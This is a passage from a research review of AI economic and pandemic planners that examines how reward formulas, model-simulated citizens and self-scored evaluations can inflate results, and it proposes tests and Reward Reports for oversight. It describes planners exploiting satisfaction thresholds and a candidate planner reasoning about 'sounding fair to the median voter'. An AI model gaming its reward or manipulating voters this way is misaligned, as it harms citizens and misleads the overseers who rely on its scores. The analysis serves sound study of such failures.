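Welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income. The researchers used two definitions of utility. *Isoelastic* utility, which is much like the AI Economist's, rises with income after tax and rebate and falls with hours of work. *Bounded* utility, meant to imitate people who are not perfectly rational, subtracts a further penalty whenever the worker is dissatisfied. A language model classifies the worker as satisfied or dissatisfied based on the persona and the worker's finances. In one example, an entrepreneur earned about $180,000, kept 68% of the next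 dollar (above a target of 65%) and paid about 22% of income in tax (below a limit of 25%), and the model classified the entrepreneur as satisfied.

In the bounded setting, the planner's reward therefore depends partly on opinions that a language model attributes to fictional people.

### Where the 93% gain comes from

In the main result of *LLM Economist*, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the American federal schedule, while a tuned "Saez" schedule raised it by 114%. Both figures come from the bounded setting, which uses the seven federal tax brackets.

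The penalty for dissatisfaction is large enough that removing it could produce much of this gain without making anyone richer. The researchers chose it so that a tax rate one bracket away from what a worker wants would halve that worker's utility. Satisfying the worker therefore doubles it. Suppose a new tax schedule satisfies everyone but leaves incomes and hours unchanged. If every worker was dissatisfied before, welfare rises by 100%. If the dissatisfied workers would have accounted for half of total welfare without the penalty, it rises by 33%.

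The published gain combines the effects of satisfaction, money and work in a single figure. For one worker whose utility the researchers plotted, the penalty initially took away about 30,000 points, and the final schedule restored nearly all of them. This suggests that satisfaction contributed a lot, but one worker's result is not enough to determine how much it contributed overall.

The researchers got the 114% by trying a grid of small changes to the language model's own schedule and keeping the best one, because they could not estimate a single elasticity for seven brackets. The figure is therefore also not a test of the Saez formula. A search like this should rarely do worse than its starting point, so the result mainly shows that a schedule about 10% better existed near the one where the planner stopped.

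In the isoelastic setting, which had three brackets and no judgments of satisfaction, a Saez schedule calculated from the workers' measured responses also beat the planner. *LLM Economist* does not compare its planner with the federal schedule in that setting, so all the evidence that the planner improves on American taxes comes from the experiment in which a language model judged part of the citizens' utility.

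### When one model plays everyone

In the main experiments, the same model proposed the taxes, chose the workers' hours and rated their satisfaction. Language models also wrote the personas and set the size of the penalty. A real government might find that entrepreneurs mind a tax less than it expected, but this planner receives only the model's responses when prompted to answer as an entrepreneur.

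If designers leave a component out of an index, real people's life satisfaction can still reflect it. A simulated worker's satisfaction verdict is based only on the prompt and what the model associates with someone of that age and occupation, so it cannot make up for a missing component in the same way.

The verdict also creates a threshold like the one in Bhutan's happiness index. Suppose the entrepreneur must keep at least 65% of the next dollar to be satisfied, and has $10,000 of income in a bracket taxed at 36%. Cutting the rate to 35% saves the entrepreneur $100 a year, but removes the penalty and could double their measured utility. A planner would be rewarded for finding such thresholds, even if no real entrepreneur would notice the difference.

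In the ordinary runs, the planner can influence the verdicts only through tax rates. In an election version, it can also use words, because candidates for planner publish a platform each tax year and the workers vote. In one example, a candidate reasons that its proposal protects its own margin "while sounding fair to the median voter". If the voters run on the same model as the candidate, phrases that the model tends to treat as fair could win votes regardless of the policy's effects.

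Elections also produced the familiar problem of a majority benefiting at a minority's expense. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, and the third's utility was about 25% lower than theirs. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare changed sharply or gradually depending on how good the winner's taxes were.

No one yet knows how much welfare scores are inflated when the same model plays both the planner and the citizens. The planner scored 90.0% of the maximum with Llama 3.1 8B and 98.2% with GPT-4o, but the researchers appear to have changed the model for planner and workers together. The comparison therefore does not show whether citizens simulated by one model would like taxes set by another. A more direct check would be to ask a different model, or real people with similar jobs and incomes, to judge the finished tax schedule.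 This check becomes more important as models improve, because a stronger planner will also be better at finding the thresholds in a faulty reward.

### A planner asked to do what is best

The planner in *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is a language model with no formula to maximise. Its prompt lists every citizen's income and wealth, past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality, followed by an instruction to set the tax rates that are, in the model's judgement, "best for society".

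The designers have thereby left the choice of welfare function to the model. Shi, Ma and colleagues point out in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* that the values behind such choices remain largely unexamined. They created a test in which a language model distributes tasks among recipients who would get different returns from them. Critics can work out the trade-offs implied by a written formula such as the Human Development Index, but when a model is simply asked to do what is best, they have to infer the trade-offs from the taxes. A new version of the model could also change those trade-offs without anyone editing the prompt.

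TaxAgent's simulation has 50 households and runs for 120 months. A language model sets each household's willingness to work and the share of its money it spends, and reviews the household's past decisions every quarter. Wang and colleagues compare the tax planner with Saez taxes, the American federal schedule and no taxes, scoring all four on equality times productivity, the AI Economist's objective. The planner had no clear advantage in the first 40 months, then led the other systems to the end. It did so by favouring equality and giving some of it up when productivity fell sharply.

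The researchers call this result robust because it held with other language models. But with GPT-4o as the planner, the score dropped after month 100 to roughly the level of the other tax systems.

Some of the planner's lead over Saez could also reflect higher prices, because the study defines productivity as the citizens' average wealth, with no adjustment for inflation. Inflation was about 8% in the planner's economy, enough to more than double prices in ten years, while the Saez economy had the lowest inflation of the four. Inflation cannot explain the whole ranking, though, because the untaxed economy had the most inflation and the worst score.

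In Feng, Lu and colleagues' *SimCity* (2025), a language model runs the government, whose task is to improve social welfare as measured by consumption, investment, inflation and GDP. It can save tax revenue or spend it on public buildings or a basic income. The measures include GDP at current prices, which a government can raise through inflation alone, and nothing specifies how much each measure counts. The researchers tested whether the simulated economy behaves like a real one, but not whether this government makes citizens better off.

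### Do simulated citizens behave like real ones?

SimCity provides some of the best evidence that language models can simulate citizens' economic behaviour. Its 1,000 households spent a smaller share of their income on food as they grew richer, a pattern known as Engel's law. When prices rose, they cut back less on food than on vehicles. Unemployment moved in the opposite direction to inflation and economic growth, as economists would expect. The patterns held in three runs with different random seeds.

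Language models are trained on many descriptions of these patterns, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than it would be for a program without that training. Tax planning also requires knowing the size of a response, not only its direction. Feng and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real data, and they had to add checks against extreme decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude.

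A cash grant is a more demanding test, because economists have measured how people respond to one. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model citizens in a simulated Nepalese tourist town and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, 5,000 rupees each. After thirteen simulated days, the recipients had spent 3% to 4% of the money by two measures, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Studies of people often follow spending for about three months, so the shorter simulation may explain part of the difference, but spending showed little sign of picking up.

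Tourist money also stayed with the businesses that received it. From the lowest tourism setting to the highest, arrivals rose twelvefold and business revenue more than fourfold, but wages barely moved and citizens changed only 0.3% of the prices on the town's menus. A planner trained in this town could learn to set policy as if cash grants did nothing for local trade and taxing businesses cost workers nothing.

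Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while deleting the simulated citizens' memories had no detectable effect. If the choice of model determines how citizens behave, it can also determine which tax looks best. The researchers used fairly small models, so larger ones might do better, but their main model was considerably newer than the one in *LLM Economist* and still produced citizens who hoarded their grants.

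Results may also depend on whether a simulation uses trained networks or language models. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, built similar worlds with each. With trained networks, citizens did the most building relative to trading under a mixed system in which the government carried out their votes. With language models, the system that encouraged the most building depended on whether the program running the world was set to favour equality or productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory, and the two worlds differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the method can change the conclusion.

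In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households directly to imitate behaviour recorded in survey data. The distribution of the households' consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the true figures. When a language model tested tax policies in this simulated economy before choosing one, simulated GDP was 8.9% higher than when it chose without testing, or 10.3% higher during a simulated epidemic. Testing policies in the same simulation that scores them gives the planner a built-in advantage, and higher GDP need not mean higher welfare, as TaxAI showed.

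These households represent the population much more convincingly than the personas do. But Mi and colleagues found that changes in individual behaviour were harder to predict than levels, especially changes in hours worked, which is the behaviour an income tax is most likely to affect. The Lucas critique also applies again, because households built by imitation have learned only how people acted under past taxes.

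Simulating a reform that has already happened would test this more directly. *S²-MAS* (2026) applies learned household rules to China's income-tax reform of October 2018, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. It simulates each of 1,060 urban households for four months with the reform and four without it, to show how the household divides the extra income between spending and saving. Even here, a good match could partly reflect memorised data, because the researchers have not established that these households were absent from the data used to develop the rules.

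## How learned policies are tested, and what the tests leave out

Even when the simulated citizens are realistic, researchers still have to decide how to judge the policy a planner learns. The table compares how they did this for eight of the main planners.

| Planner | Reward | Score in the evaluation | Baselines | Test with real people | Test under changed assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
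| Simulated New York, by Tseng and colleagues | Mean quality of life | Same as the reward | None | No, though players vote on laws | Food, technology and disease |
| AI Economist, by Zheng and colleagues | Equality × productivity, or weighted utility | Same as the reward | No tax, US federal rates, Saez taxes | Yes, in a simpler game | Six worlds, with retraining |
| Federal pandemic planner, by Trott and colleagues | Weighted sum of health and output | Same as the reward | Real policies of 2020–21 | No | Two parameters, without retraining |
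| Town pandemic planner, by Pan and colleagues | Health and economy, without political cost | A second reward that includes political cost | Smaller networks | No | Accuracy of infection data |
| Tax learner, by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Welfare inferred from purchases | Same as the reward | Best fixed tax | No | Proof covers any sequence of people |
| Democratic AI, by Koster and colleagues | Simulated votes | Real votes | Three hand-written rules, human referees | Yes | Five distributions of coins |
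| LLM Economist | Weighted utility, partly judged by a language model | Same as the reward | US federal rates, tuned Saez taxes | No | Other language models |
| TaxAgent | None; the prompt asks for what is best for society | Equality × productivity | No tax, US federal rates, Saez taxes | No | Other language models |

Researchers tested five of these eight planners on the same number the planners were trained to maximise. Such a test shows whether training worked and whether the learned policy beats a simpler one on that number. It cannot reveal a Goodhart effect, because the harm lies in whatever the number omits. In the earlier example of dividing 12 units among food, health and free time, moving from an even split to one with no free time raised the index by 22% but lowered true welfare by 18%. An evaluator who saw only the index would report the 22% gain, and repeating the runs or making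 the simulation more accurate would only make the evaluator more confident in it.

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by design. Koster and colleagues partly avoided it, because real voters could expose errors in the simulated voters. TaxAgent's prompt includes recent figures for both equality and productivity, so its score is less independent than it looks.

The choice of score can also decide which policy ranks first, as it did among the AI Economist's baselines. Rawat describes a later planner that Mi and colleagues trained in the TaxAI economy. They reported a fourfold gain in GDP per person over Saez taxes and a nineteenfold gain over the 2022 US federal tax schedule. Saez taxes are not designed to maximise output, so their lower GDP is not evidence that citizens live worse under them. Gains that large from a tax change are also implausible, and probably reflect the simulation more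 than tax policy.

### Pandemic advice scored by its own formula

In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) set out to test pandemic advice before any government relied on it. They first trained a planner on Covid-19 records from 186 countries. Every seven days, the planner chose one of three lockdown levels and one of three travel restriction levels. Its reward was the fall in infections, plus half the fall in deaths, plus half the rise in recoveries.

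The researchers then compared the planner with real governments, starting both from the same conditions. After 100 weeks, the planner's total reward was about 12.5% of the population, against 9.5% for the governments. This comparison again used the reward as the score, so the result depends on the reward formula.

Suppose the infection term counts people who are currently ill, as it would in the epidemic model the researchers used later. The score falls by 1 when a person becomes ill and rises by 1 when the illness ends, with a further 0.5 added if the person recovers. An infection that ends in recovery therefore adds 0.5 overall, an infection that ends in death subtracts 0.5, and avoiding infection adds nothing. If 2% of infections are fatal, 100 infections add 48 points, ignoring discounting.

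Under that reading, a higher total could mean more illness. Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that their planner reduced infections and deaths, but they report only the combined total and the mix of restrictions when comparing it with governments. Separate counts of infections and deaths would show whether the planner reduced them.

The planner's restrictions are also puzzling, because it never chose a strict lockdown even though nothing in the reward counts against one. It combined a moderate lockdown with suspended flights 57% of the time, and suspended flights without a lockdown 41% of the time, whereas governments imposed no restrictions 57% of the time. One possible explanation is that governments ordered strict lockdowns when outbreaks were already severe, so the records associate strict rules with rising cases. A planner trained on those records could treat strict lockdowns as a cause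 of rising cases rather than a response to them.

For the second part of the framework, Abdollahi and colleagues trained a planner in an epidemic model that moves people between five groups: susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered and dead. During training, recoveries rose while infections and deaths fell. Reporting the groups separately was better than reporting a single total. But the researchers tested the planner in the same model they trained it in, and they compared its late performance with its early performance rather than with a fixed policy.

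Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a planner may learn quirks of a simulation instead of how real epidemics behave. A harder test would run the planner trained on real records in the epidemic model without further training. They also acknowledge that their planner learned from complete records, while governments faced a new disease without such data.

### A test that could reveal a Goodhart effect

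None of the planners in the table has gone through a full test for Goodhart effects, but researchers have already carried out most of the parts:

1. Score the policy on welfare measures that played no part in training. Pan and colleagues did this with political cost, and the TaxAI researchers did it when they checked household utility under a planner trained on GDP.

2. Report how the worst-off fare, and the whole distribution, beside the mean. The TaxAI researchers gave separate figures for the richest tenth of households and the poorer half.

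3. Count deaths and departures, and keep everyone who was present at the start in the average. In their later study of a shared pool of resources, Koster and colleagues recorded whether all four players were still active. In a simulation like the AI Economist, where nobody can emigrate, the designers would first have to make leaving possible.

4. Vary the weights in the index and retrain the planner for each set. Rawat describes a climate-policy system called JUSTICE, which divides the world into 57 regions. Its researchers trained it with 100 different weightings of low temperature against high economic output. They kept the policies that no other run had beaten on both goals, and reported inequality between regions alongside them.

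5. Increase optimisation in steps, through longer training or larger networks, and plot the withheld measures against the reward. Pan and colleagues did this with network size.

6. Change the citizens' behavioural rules without letting the planner retrain. Trott and colleagues changed the strength of two effects in their model. According to Rawat, Hinterlang and Taenzer went further by taking interest-rate rules learned in a model of the American economy and trying them in eleven other economic models. Inflation and output varied less under the learned rules than under standard formulas for setting interest rates.

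7. Compare the planner with a fixed policy under the same conditions. The AI Economist had three baselines. In a small experiment on saving and consumption, Rawat gave every method the same 30 starting points and the same sequences of economic shocks, so none could win by drawing an easier economy. Neither of the two reinforcement-learning methods beat the classical solution.

An invented example shows why several of these steps are needed together. A city starts with 100 citizens, and its planner's reward is the mean quality of life of those still alive.

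| Policy | Mean of the living (the reward) | Deaths | Mean with the dead as zero | Citizens with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tax and welfare payment | 5.0 | 2 | 4.90 | 70 |
| Planner early in training | 5.4 | 2 | 5.29 | 72 |
| Planner late in training | 5.8 | 12 | 5.10 | 61 |

The planner earns its highest reward late in training, but ten more people die and eleven fewer have jobs under the late version than under an earlier one. If the dead are counted as zero, the early version ranks first. The late version still beats the fixed policy on that measure, so an evaluator who compared only those two would have approved it and missed the decline, which is visible only when several stages of training are tested.

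A withheld measure loses some of its independence once designers use it to choose between planners. Suppose they train 50 planners that would all leave 70 citizens in work on average, but chance gives each test result a standard deviation of about 2. The best of the 50 will typically show 74 or 75 citizens in work. If the designers choose that planner because of this result, its job figure will be too high, and they will have started to optimise employment as well. They therefore need fresh runs to check the figure, and at least one other measure that they look at only after choosing.

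Designers may overlook the same thing both when they write the reward and when they choose the withheld measures. If a simulation contains nothing that represents loneliness, its output cannot show that a policy made people lonely. Tests with real people can help, but a vote or a score from a game captures only part of their experience. Researchers could also ask participants an open question, such as what had become worse under the new policy, and use the answers to choose measures for the next test.

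### Tax collection in New York State

New York State's tax department is a rare example of a government agency using reinforcement learning in the field. In December 2009, it began using a system, developed with IBM, that recommends what to do about overdue tax debts. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system works.

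New York State's tax collection system uses about 200 facts about each debtor, such as past payments and bankruptcies. It can recommend a letter, a phone call, a visit, a transfer to a specialist team or no action. It can also recommend a warrant, which is a legal claim on the debtor's property, or a levy, which takes money from a source such as a bank account. The reward is the amount of money collected, although Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, note that the reward can also include other measures of compliance. The system does not set taxes or try to maximise anyone's quality of life.

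Ordinary Q-learning would choose the most valuable action for each debtor separately. This system looks for the most valuable set of actions across all debtors, within the limits of staff time and about 300 legal and business rules. A visit takes as much time as four or five phone calls, for example, so it has to bring in more money to be worthwhile. The law requires a warrant before a levy. A warrant may bring in little by itself, so the system has to learn its value partly from the levies it makes possible.

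To evaluate a policy from past records alone, Abe and colleagues gave more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. Suppose the department had sent letters to 80% of a group of similar debtors and issued warrants against the other 20%. It collected an average of $100 from each debtor who got a letter and $200 from each who got a warrant, for an overall average of $120. If the new policy would issue warrants against 60%, each past warrant counts three times (0.6/0.2) and each past letter counts half (0.4/0.8). The estimated average under the new policy is $160.

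By this method, the learned policy did much better than the department's old practice. But the method assumes that debtors who received warrants were otherwise like those who received letters. If staff had reserved warrants for people they knew had money, the estimate would be too high.

Miller and colleagues report that in the system's first year, collections rose by $83 million, or 8%, between 2009 and 2010, compared with the usual 2% to 4% a year. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and served 3% fewer levies. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in a summary with the same title as the 2010 paper, put the reduction at 35,000 taxpayers.

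These figures compare one year with the next, so other changes could have contributed. Miller and colleagues argue that conditions in 2010 should have made collection harder. A new programme for finding debtors' bank accounts had already made 2009 unusually successful, and the department was short of staff for much of 2010. That makes their case more plausible, but a control group would have provided better evidence. The software can run two models side by side until one is clearly better. The department could have used the same approach to keep a random group of debtors under its old rules and measure how much of the $83 million came from the new system.

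The counts of warrants and levies are valuable because the reward did not include them. A system that raised revenue simply by treating debtors more harshly would probably have increased them. Instead, revenue per warrant rose by 22%, as one would expect if the system had become better at finding people who could pay. It also helped that the system could not change the legal rules to collect more. But the counts leave out who received the warrants, and whether a family missed its rent or a small firm had to close. To support their verdict that "all parties win", Miller and colleagues would need evidence on those outcomes too.

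### Monitoring a policy after it takes effect

Some effects appear only after a policy has been running for a while. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *exogenous feedback* for changes that a learning system causes outside the environment its designers modelled. For example, a system that recommends news articles to get clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. A tax planner might similarly create a market for advice on shifting income between years, so that citizens who would never have thought of it themselves could do it.

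*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) warns that the danger grows when many systems learn at once, because they can react to one another before regulators can step in. Its example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms set one another off and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss. The paper recommends that designers compare such systems with conventional methods, show that losses cannot spread, and specify their simulations well enough for regulators to check the learned behaviour.

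*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers would update for as long as a system is in use. The document records what the system optimises, whom it affects, how the designers built and tested it, and how people can contest its decisions. It also lists ways similar systems have exploited their rewards, the events that should trigger a review, and every change to the system with the reason for it.

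A Reward Report separates performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics are quantities that designers include in the reward or use to tune the system. Oversight metrics stay out of the reward, and designers must explain why they excluded these metrics and why the metrics need monitoring. This would make the first step of the test above routine.

For the simulated New York, mean quality of life would be the performance metric, and deaths, employment and the score of the poorest neighbourhood could be oversight metrics. The designers could list as a known failure that the mean may rise when the worst-off citizens die. A sudden increase in deaths would trigger a review. For New York State's tax system, dollars collected would be the performance metric, and warrants, levies and business closures would be oversight metrics.

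Gilbert and colleagues gave worked examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and traffic control, but these illustrate the format rather than test whether it prevents harm. A report can help only if someone has the authority to stop or change the planner when an oversight metric gets worse. Oversight metrics can also become targets. If managers rewarded tax officials for issuing fewer warrants, the officials might make threatening phone calls instead, which the report would not include.
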